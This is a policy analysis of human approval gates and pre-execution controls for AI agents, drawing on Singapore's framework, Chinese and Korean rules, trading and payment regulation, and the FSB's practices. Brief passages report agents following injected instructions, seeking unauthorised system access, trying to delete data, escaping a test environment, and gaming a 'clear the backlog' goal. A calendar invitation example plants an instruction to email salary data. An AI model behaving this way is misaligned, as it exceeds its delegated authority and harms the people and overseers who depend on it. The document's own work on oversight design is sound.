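Singapore already has a framework written for AI agents, while NIST is still working out how to fit its controls to them. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced the first version on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) then revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies. The current text, version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from 20 May and was updated on 5 June.

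Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore has no legislation specifically on the use of AI, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, so any liability for a mistaken payment would have to come from more general law.

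The framework has four parts. A company first assesses the agent's risks and limits its powers. It then makes people accountable for the agent, adds technical controls such as testing and monitoring, and gives users the information and training they need. IMDA treats this as a cycle, so a company that detects an anomaly during monitoring should return to the risk assessment.

### Limits before deployment

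IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). If the invoice agent has to follow a fixed procedure, it has less autonomy but can still access the bank. Removing its payment tool reduces its action-space without changing how freely it makes decisions.

The risk assessment covers the impact of a mistake and its likelihood. Access to sensitive data and irreversible actions increase the impact. Complex tasks and exposure to outside systems increase the likelihood. The invoice agent looks risky on both measures because it sends money and reads files from strangers.

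IMDA recommends least privilege, a way to take the agent offline, and limits that software enforces outside the model. In its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps, it advises against using the unmodified product for financial transactions.

Each agent should have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, listed in a central register and tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Allowing a supervising agent seems a mistake unless that agent's own entry leads to a person. The records should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.

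As a rule of thumb, employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, if a clerk can pay up to €10,000, an agent acting for her shouldn't be able to pay €18,000. IMDA admits that existing identity systems work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates sub-agents.

In one case study, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 sets strict limits of this kind on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt. The agent sees reference codes instead of salaries and bank details. The ceiling would stop an inflated total but presumably not a swap of two employees'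 salaries, so the company still needs its checks on individual accounts.

### Actions that should wait for approval

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments;
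- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work;
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

Read literally, the second item covers every payment and every email. But elsewhere IMDA accepts an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments "above a predefined amount". Each company therefore has to set its own threshold, and two companies following the framework could treat the same €9,900 payment differently.

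The framework is clearer about cases where the human supervisor is unreachable. The system should then refuse the action by default. A system that sends a payment after ten minutes unless a clerk objects would not meet this standard.

To reduce approval fatigue, IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to state the risk. It suggests that approvers edit an agent's plan when a yes or no would be too crude. For high-risk actions, a company can require approvers to give a written reason. The company should also track how often approvers reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, to detect approvals given without real review.

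These measurements affect what a company has to log. IMDA leaves the choice of events largely to the company, but it prioritizes high-risk activities such as financial transactions and wants failure records that nobody can delete. It doesn't prescribe the fields of an approval record, but a company needs to record when each request appeared and when the approver answered to calculate response times, and who the approver was to identify careless approvers.

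### What the companies did

Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake could be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the person who made the request confirms; a reviewer audits a selection later |
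| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose and propose, then wait for an engineer |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

This is a sensible use of the framework, and withholding the riskiest actions is safer than relying on a tired approver. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) interprets the case studies as accepting limits to how much a person can supervise. But access requests look misplaced in the first row, where Dayos considers everything reversible, because revoking someone's access doesn't erase the files they have already copied. The person who confirms the action is also the person who wanted the access, so the confirmation is a poor check.

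In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, an approval can remain in effect after the situation that justified it has changed. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can become permanent for a project. Tencent partly compensates by requiring new approval if a later command looks suspicious, even when it resembles one the user has already allowed.

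The framework also describes a trial in which Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. When helping people apply for social assistance, the agent included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. In another use, it sometimes followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. A person approving the finished application would have to read all of it to catch the irrelevant details.

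The case studies report savings, such as $121,000 a year in licence fees at Dayos, but not how many of the agents' mistakes human approvers caught. They are useful as design examples but provide little evidence of how well the approval gates work.

### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

A meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 produced a more ambitious principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and proposes human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The company can relax the approval requirements if an agent demonstrates reliability, an approach known as graduated autonomy.

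The idea gives people a reason to stop requiring approval for actions that never go wrong, but neither Bengio and colleagues nor IMDA specifies how good a record has to be. In one of IMDA's case studies, for example, Stability Solutions has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this to become unnecessary as the agent improves, but doesn't say how reliable the agent must be before the vetting stops.

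If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 payments without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. If a review costs €2 and always catches a mistake, dropping the review saves money only if the error rate is below €2 divided by the cost of a mistake.

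| Action | Cost of a mistake | Error rate at which review stops paying | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | €20 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| Small payment, mostly recoverable | €200 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Large payment, lost entirely | €18,000 | 1 in 9,000 | About 27,000 |

The costs are assumed, but the pattern should hold for most realistic figures. A company can justify relaxing the gate for password resets within days, but one making 1,000 large payments a month would need more than two years of clean results to do the same for those payments. Most companies make far fewer, so they would need longer. Under graduated autonomy, an agent's record alone will therefore rarely justify removing the gate for large irreversible payments.

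Even these figures are optimistic, because reviewers can miss mistakes. If they notice only half of the agent's mistakes, the company needs twice as many clean cases. It can estimate what share they notice by adding known errors to the review queue. The log must also keep the agent's original proposals, because a list of completed payments would not show the mistakes that reviewers corrected.

An agent's record also has to be for the same kind of action. Thousands of correct payments to existing suppliers are weak evidence that the agent will pay a new one correctly, and weaker still when a fraudster can study the agent and design an invoice to fool it. A company could reasonably relax the gate for existing suppliers while keeping it for new suppliers and changed bank details.

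*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes assessing an agent's technical capability separately from the autonomy it is allowed. Good test results should inform how much autonomy the agent gets but not determine it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so an agent's powers have to stay within what it can reliably handle alone. This suggests narrowing the agent's permissions when an approval gate is removed, for example by lowering its payment limit.

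GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, relaxed its approval requirements partly for a different reason. It first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It later let users run agents in sandboxes, closed environments where some commands need no approval. A sandbox limits the damage an unreliable agent can do, so GovTech doesn't need a long record of good behaviour to justify relaxing approval. This is probably the better approach wherever a sandbox is possible, but payments have to take effect outside the sandbox.

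#### When the model changes

If a company spends two years collecting evidence about an agent, its supplier will probably replace the underlying model during that time. The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a review and suggests that they may need a full one, but it doesn't require companies to reinstate the approval gate.

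It should come back by default, at least for irreversible actions. The company can still use the old record by running the new model on thousands of saved invoices, without access to the bank, and comparing its proposed payments with the ones that people finally approved. This takes hours rather than years. The test can't reproduce a supplier's reply to an email the old agent never sent, so the company still needs some live cases under human approval.

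All this assumes that the company knows about the change. If it rents the agent from a supplier that updates the model without notice, its approval rules will be based on evidence about software it no longer uses. The contract should therefore require notice, and preferably let the company stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Bengio and colleagues cite research from Shanghai AI Lab in which storing particular experiences in memory made agents that learn from their work less safe. Checking a sample of actions after relaxing the gate helps detect such changes, but slowly. If the company reviews 50 of 1,000 monthly payments and the error rate jumps to 2%, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one bad payment in the first month, by the end of which about 20 will have gone out.

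### China: three kinds of decision

Chinese authorities issued their own guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists the issuing bodies as the Cyberspace Administration, the main planning commission and the industry ministry. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. The government also wants adoption of agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027, so it has little interest in restricting them generally.

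China's framework, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divides decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

The categories in the Chinese text resemble the three rows at Dayos, but the text doesn't assign particular actions to them. IMDA lists payments and deletions as actions that might require approval. The Chinese text also protects the "user", who may not be the person affected. When an employer uses a recruitment agent, the employer has the final say and the provision gives the rejected applicant no protection.

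In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filings, testing and product recalls under existing law. For office work and entertainment, the text relies mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. A hospital agent could therefore need testing that an invoice agent doesn't, even though the invoice agent might be able to transfer all the money out of a company's account.

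The provisions on security and governance contain no penalties or start date of their own. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* cites Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, who sees the text as supporting the government's wider AI programme and expects legislation to follow. Binding technical rules may come before that legislation. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that China's standards body has announced a mandatory national standard on security requirements for AI agent applications, which will set a binding minimum once it is final.

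### South Korea: a duty that ignores the word "agent"

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched its framework. Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to ensure human management and supervision. They must also manage risks, protect users and keep records of what they did to make the system safe and reliable.

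High-impact AI means systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including healthcare, energy, hiring and loan decisions. The definition applies whether or not the system is an agent, so it can cover a program that only scores job applicants as well as an agent that also sends the rejections. Article 34 doesn't require a person to approve each rejection, and it has no equivalent of IMDA's list of actions that should wait for human approval.

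*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how countries govern AI agents partly by whether they have an official document specifically on agents. South Korea's Act wouldn't meet that criterion, but it is the only one of these three national texts that already imposes a legally binding oversight duty on companies.

If a company neglects human supervision, the science ministry can investigate and order it to correct the problem or stop. The company can be fined only if it ignores the order. The administrative fine is at most 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Even this sanction normally wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't among the listed areas.

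## Finance: automatic limits before trades and customer approval before payments

Most AI laws do not cover paying a supplier, but financial law does, and it required checks before execution long before companies had AI agents. In share trading, these checks are mostly automatic limits, because nobody could approve thousands of orders a second. EU law generally requires the customer to approve each payment, but there are exceptions that matter a lot when an agent is involved.

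### What a US broker has to block

Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without filtering them first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. A broker that trades directly on an exchange, or gives its customers access to one, must have controls reasonably designed to stop:

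- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold;
- orders outside set limits on price or size, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates;
- orders that break a rule the broker has to satisfy before sending them, or that come from someone without permission to trade.

The rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own and has to defend them as reasonable if something goes wrong. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over the risk controls, so a hedge fund can't raise its own limit while it is losing money. For much the same reason, an AI agent's payment limit belongs outside the model, so the agent can't raise it.

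The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

### The EU's list of controls

Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied since January 2018 to EU investment firms that trade by algorithm. It is more specific than the US rule about which controls a firm needs but, like that rule, lets the firm set the figures. Most of the controls have a plausible equivalent for the invoice agent (the figures in the last column are only illustrations).

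| Control | What it does in trading | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Block an invoice more than 2% above the purchase order |
| Maximum order value and volume | Keeps unusually large orders off the market | Block any payment above €10,000 |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations sent | Allow 20 payment requests a minute |
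| Repeated execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repetitions | Stop after 50 payments |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once | Cancel every payment the bank hasn't yet made |

Once the throttle has disabled the trading system, only a designated employee can switch the system back on. That person makes one decision every few hundred or few thousand actions, which is far more realistic than approving each one.

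The regulation allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must also monitor trading in real time, and the system must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. An algorithm can send thousands of orders in that time, so the alerts can't replace the pre-trade limits.

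To show that it complies, the firm carries out an annual self-assessment, which its internal auditors check and its senior management approves. High-frequency traders must keep records of their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. Every firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can use the kill function. Few companies could currently trace each of their agents' tool calls in this way. National authorities can fine firms that neglect these duties, and EU law requires the maximum fine to be at least €5 million or 10% of annual turnover.

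### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a working limit

The US rule was already in force when Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders, because a technician missed one. The new software reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server received orders carrying that flag and ran Power Peg.

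Power Peg split each customer order into many small ones. It should have stopped once it had filled the customer's order, but a 2005 code change had disconnected the counter that tracked filled shares, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

Staff were available to intervene. Knight's systems had sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

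A maximum order size would not have helped, because the average trade was about 100 shares. A price collar might have caught some of the orders, but many were close to the market price. The SEC pointed to a simpler control that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That comparison would have shown almost immediately that Knight was trading far more shares than its customers had requested.

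A capital threshold would also have stopped the orders. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together, and grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a working limit would have blocked further orders after about one second.

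Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. Its trading loss was nearly 40 times as large, and it needed a $400 million rescue within days, so the penalty was probably not its main incentive to improve. The SEC also faulted the chief executive's annual certification because it confirmed that Knight had processes for complying but not that its controls complied.

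The equivalent mistake for the invoice agent would be to limit each payment to €10,000 but set no daily total. A faulty agent could then send €9,900 to the same supplier 300 times. Every payment would pass the check, and the company would lose almost €3 million.

#### A warning the trader could dismiss

Citigroup's London trading business had limits in May 2022, but some only produced warnings. A trader who meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares accidentally created one worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

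The trader had seen a pop-up containing alerts about the order and was able to override it without scrolling through them all. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024. The FCA criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. A legitimate reason for a $444 billion sale is unlikely to arise, so letting a person decide had no benefit.

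### Payments: approval tied to one amount and one payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments. The customer has to supply at least two independent elements from different categories: something only she knows (such as a PIN), something only she has (such as a registered phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint).

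For remote payments the bank must also use dynamic linking, which Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets out. Suppose a clerk wants to pay €18,000 to a supplier:

1. The bank shows the clerk the amount and the payee.
2. She confirms with her fingerprint on her registered phone.
3. The phone and the bank generate a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee.
4. If malware then changes either of them, the code no longer works and the bank rejects the payment.

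If a customer approves a batch of payments, the authentication code covers the total and the specified payees. This approval gate is very good in one respect, because the bank can't carry out a different payment from the one the customer approved.

Customer approval does not protect against fake invoices. If a fraudster sends a convincing one, the clerk sees the fraudster's account on the screen and approves the payment. Another check offers some protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorises a euro transfer, and warn the customer if they don't match. The customer can ignore the warning, and businesses that submit payments in batches can opt out of the check.

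The directive uses liability rules to push banks to authenticate payments. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and correctly recorded the payment. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. Business customers can agree to give up much of this protection, so the company with the invoice agent would need to check its bank contract before relying on it.

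### Exemptions that let payments through without a person

The bank may skip strong authentication in several situations. Besides minor cases such as contactless payments, parking machines and transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank, these are the main ones:

| Exemption | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to €30 each, with a cap on either the running total (€100) or the number in a row (five) |
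| Trusted payees | The customer has used strong authentication to put the payee on a list |
| Recurring payments | Same amount and same payee, with strong authentication the first time |
| Low-risk payments | Up to €500, if the bank's risk analysis finds nothing suspicious and its fraud rate is low enough |
| Secure corporate processes | Only for business payers, if the authorities are satisfied that the process is at least as secure |

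Payments that the seller initiates, such as a subscription whose amount varies from month to month, can also go through without new authentication if the customer authenticated when setting up the arrangement.

The corporate exemption is the most important one for the invoice agent, and it has no maximum amount. Large companies often send payment files straight from their accounting systems to the bank over a dedicated connection. The bank checks that the file comes from the company, but it doesn't ask an employee to confirm each payment. If the agent can write to that file, the bank could send the €18,000 without anyone approving it and still comply with the rules.

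This exemption looks poorly suited to agents. It depends on a process being secure, which mainly means preventing outsiders from sending payments, and that doesn't stop a company's own agent from misreading an invoice. The process may also have satisfied the authorities years before the company connected an agent to it. A company that connects an agent should treat it as a new risk, even if the connection to the bank hasn't changed.

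The trusted payee exemption fits agents much better. An agent could pay suppliers on the list without interrupting anyone, but adding a supplier would still require strong authentication. A daily limit would also be sensible, because the exemption doesn't cap the amount.

### When an agent pays

Suppose a woman asks her shopping agent to buy a concert ticket for at most €120 as soon as sales open at three in the morning. She is asleep when the agent finds one for €95.

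Strong authentication relies on the customer being there to confirm the payment. An AI agent can't supply her fingerprint. It could hold her password and control her phone, but then a successful authentication would no longer show that she had approved the payment. Sharing her credentials might also count as gross negligence, which could leave her to bear the loss if someone misused them.

Dynamic linking creates another problem. When she gave her instruction, she didn't know the final price and may not have known the seller, so her approval couldn't be linked to both an amount and a payee.

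The agent could fill the basket and wake the customer to confirm the order. That satisfies the rules and is the best option for an expensive or unusual purchase, but it defeats the purpose of having an agent buy a ticket at three in the morning.

#### Signed mandates

Google tried to solve this with the Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. The protocol uses mandates, digitally signed records of what the buyer has allowed. As Google first described it, a purchase works roughly like this:

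1. The buyer signs an intent mandate with her conditions, such as one ticket for a given concert, at most €120, by Friday.
2. The agent finds a ticket, and the seller confirms the item and the final price.
3. If the buyer is present, she signs a cart mandate for that exact purchase. If she isn't, the agent can go ahead as long as the purchase meets the conditions in her intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

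The cart mandate fits dynamic linking well, since the buyer approves a known amount to a known seller. The intent mandate doesn't fit well, because it remains valid if the price rises from €95 to €115, whereas dynamic linking requires any change in the amount to invalidate the approval. EU rules already allow a customer to approve a maximum when the final amount of a card payment is unknown, as with a hotel deposit, but in that case the customer knows which hotel she is dealing with. A payment based only on an intent mandate therefore probably needs an exemption or some other legal route, such as treating the seller as the one who initiates it.

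The intent mandate is an automatic limit that the customer sets, not an approval of the payment. It lets the bank reject a €300 ticket, and the signature gives both sides better evidence than a chat log if they later disagree about what she asked for. But her conditions would not stop a fraudster from selling her agent a fake ticket for €119, or the agent from buying a seat behind a pillar.

#### The new EU regulation and the supervisors

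The EU is replacing much of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. Under the Commission's original proposal, the regulation would apply 18 months after it enters into force, so the existing rules on strong authentication still govern payments in December 2026.

The Commission's 2023 proposal has no rules specifically for AI agents, but two of its changes could help. It would let both authentication elements come from the same category if they are independent, giving designers more freedom. It would also give customers the same refund rights for seller-initiated payments as for direct debits, which they can generally reverse within eight weeks. A refund right suits the concert ticket quite well because the buyer can check the purchase when she wakes up. It would be much less suitable for a company that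 pays 1,000 invoices a month and may not notice a mistake until the annual audit.

Supervisors have begun to address AI agents directly. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The wider audience makes sense because a shopping agent may belong to a company that is neither the buyer's bank nor the seller. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the regulator's supervisory work and live testing with firms.

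*Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial services regulator (DFSA), distinguishes between an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. It also covers how to complete unfinished work and reconcile the results after an interruption. A company that stops its agent halfway through 300 payments would need to know which suppliers it has already paid. The DFSA states that the paper creates no supervisory requirements.

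### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The most detailed international advice comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. It published a draft of 12 practices for financial institutions in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Most of the practices concern AI use in general, but the one on human oversight includes substantial guidance on agents.

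#### The June draft

The draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests three controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, particularly with customers' money:

- human approval, or approval by two people, above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment;
- an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

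Keeping agents away from payment systems is the strictest of these. The agent can prepare the €18,000 payment, but a person has to send it. An institution that did this for every payment would lose much of the time it hoped to save, so the restriction seems most useful for large sums or while an agent is new.

Two-person approval depends on the institution knowing who its staff are, because someone who can create two staff accounts can supply both approvals. The draft describes a scenario, from a UK library of exercises for financial firms, in which an attacker uses AI agents to bypass internal controls and create staff accounts, then makes unauthorised transactions.

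The FSB's draft also says reviewers must have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. If a bank judges a clerk by how many payments she clears in an hour, she has a reason to approve them quickly, so the draft suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. It recommends investigating both reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals unchanged and patterns of overrides that suggest a wider problem with the agent.

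Some decisions can go ahead without waiting for a reviewer. In others, accuracy may matter more than speed, and the draft gives approval of a health insurance claim as an example. For highly autonomous agents, it describes a human in command. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. That is reasonable, since the draft accepts that AI may do some of the monitoring, but the draft still holds the institution and individuals accountable for the result.

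#### What changed in October

The final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). This firms up the draft, which mentioned approval at "appropriate checkpoints". The change is worthwhile because software can apply a trigger such as "any new payee" or "any changed account number", and an auditor can test it, though the institution still has to choose the triggers.

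The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The draft had suggested adapting human resources controls for this purpose. According to Reuters, the final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Some staff controls transfer well to agents, such as separate accounts, limited access and a named supervisor. Others rely on an employee's common sense or fear of losing her job. An accounts clerk told to "clear the backlog of unpaid invoices" will probably query the ones that look fraudulent. An agent might technically clear the backlog by paying them all or by marking them as paid.

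The final report introduces a principle of "least agency", according to *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article drawing on an analysis by the law firm Skadden. This principle overlaps heavily with least privilege, which the draft already recommended. The final report also keeps the draft's advice to give every agent its own identifier.

One of the FSB's case studies gives some support for these limits. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that during tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A limit on payment values would not have helped in those cases. Reuters linked the FSB's tougher stance to feedback on the draft and growing interest in agents, and mentioned policymakers' concern over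 incidents such as an OpenAI agent's escape from a test environment in July.

Institutions can avoid some of the risk by not using an agent. According to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*, the FSB wants them to consider where traditional AI would be enough. For instance, software can extract figures from a PDF without access to a bank account.

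These practices are not binding, but Skadden's lawyers expect them to shape what supervisors ask for. The FSB's members include 71 financial authorities and central banks from 25 jurisdictions, and a bank whose supervisor is among them will probably have to explain its approval triggers eventually. In its July response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry lobby, welcomed the FSB's efforts to promote a consistent approach across countries (GFMA, 2026).

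#### Doubts about the human in the loop

Five months before the FSB called for stronger oversight, officials from the FSB and the Bank of England suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, in the trade publication Risk.net).

A human approver may add very little if she can't keep up, and her presence can make it harder to tell who is responsible for a bad decision. One bank in the FSB's final report uses an agent system that monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day, according to 葉. That is over 900 a second, so having a person check every signal first would have made the system useless. The system also manages 75% of the bank's rules for preventing card fraud. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year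 earlier, though the comparison doesn't prove that the agents caused the fall.

Accountability works slowly, however. UK banks must make named senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can penalise them personally. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018, which had locked many customers out of their accounts. The prospect of a fine may make an executive more careful about connecting an agent to the payment system, but it can't stop a particular payment.

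The October practices are compatible with the officials' view if firms choose well which actions trigger human approval. A named executive can be accountable for the whole system and decide that software will handle routine payments, while people approve changes to suppliers' bank details. The executive should then be able to explain why some actions require approval and others don't. If every payment requires approval, the officials' doubts apply fully.

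### Why this is harder for other agent actions

Trading and payment checks work as well as they do partly because the actions are simple. There are only a few kinds of order or payment, and their most important features are numbers or can be matched against a list. They normally have to pass through one channel, such as a broker's gateway or a bank's interface, where software can block them. It also helps that the broker or bank running the check is a separate company that may lose money or face a penalty if the check fails.

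Other things that agents do often lack some or all of these features.

| Action | What software can easily limit | Does it pass through one channel? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share order | Price, quantity, total exposure | Usually | A bad strategy that stays within the limits |
| Payment | Amount, daily total, payee | Usually | A convincing fake invoice |
| Email | Number of messages, recipients | Often, but the agent may also have chat or web forms | False or confidential content |
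| Change to a database | Number of records | Not if several tools can reach the database | One wrong record that matters a great deal |
| Command on a computer | Permitted commands and folders | Not reliably | Nearly anything the permissions allow |

Software can limit the agent to 50 emails a day and to addresses on an approved list, but it can't measure whether an email makes a promise that the company will regret. Another AI model could check each draft for promises, but its judgement could be wrong, unlike a check that €18,000 is more than €10,000.

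Companies can make some actions more like payments by restricting the agent's tools. For example, they can replace a general email tool with one that sends a standard payment reminder and accepts only a customer number and an invoice number. They can also let the agent mark up to 100 records a day for deletion, with a month to restore them, rather than delete records itself. These restrictions make the agent less flexible, and flexibility is much of the reason for using one, so they will suit repetitive office work better than open-ended research or programming.

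Even a payment limit that works perfectly may take effect too late if the agent has other tools. Suppose an agent can't pay more than €10,000 without approval but can email suppliers, and it accepts an offer for €18,000 of equipment. The company may now have a binding contract. When the invoice arrives a month later, the payment check will block payment until the head of accounts approves it, but the company may already owe the money.

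## How a check before execution is built and recorded

A company that wants to stop its agent from accepting the €18,000 offer has to check the agent's emails as well as its payments. The same basic design works for both, because each starts as a request that other software has to carry out.

### One email, from proposal to record

1. The AI model produces a request to email the supplier, with the text "We accept your offer".
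2. An enforcement point outside the model intercepts the request before it reaches the mail server. In the system that *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes, this software treats the request as untrusted data and takes the facts it needs from the company's own records. If the agent adds that the head of accounts has already agreed, the claim counts for nothing.
3. A policy decision point, the service that applies the company's rules, evaluates the request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving it the value of the action, the record of who delegated the task, and whether the instruction came from that person or from something the agent read.
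4. The decision point allows the email, blocks it or holds it for a person. Here it holds the email, and the head of accounts sees the recipient and the full text.
5. The system records the decision. Only then does the enforcement point release or discard the email.
6. The system records the result.

Recording the decision before the action matters most when something goes wrong partway through the action. If the bank doesn't reply to a payment request, an agent that tries again may pay twice. *LEANGUARD* prevents this by reserving the payment in the record before sending the request, so the agent can't repeat it while the outcome is unknown.

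Rejected calls need an entry too. In *MAS-Lab* (2026), when an operator rejects an agent's database query, the record includes a statement that the query did not run, so an auditor doesn't have to infer this from a missing entry.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The company could tell the agent never to accept an offer without approval, and the model would usually comply. Surapani and colleagues regard instructions and safety training as a useful first filter because they reduce the number of bad requests. But neither guarantees compliance or leaves evidence that a particular request was checked.

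An outside check can also refuse a request without recognising it as an attack. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to email her salary information to an outside address. She delegated only calendar access, so the enforcement point refuses both the salary lookup and the email, even if the text looks innocent.

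*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) reports tests of this approach on four AI models. Enforcement at the tool boundary reduced "trace failure", a measure based on the agents' recorded steps, by 41.2 percentage points. It also stopped some jobs that users had requested, lowering the completion rate from 79.1% to 60.9%. That is a substantial drop, although many of the jobs completed without the check were unsafe. "In-band" review, the alternative to an outside check, performed worse and needed 930 extra model calls.

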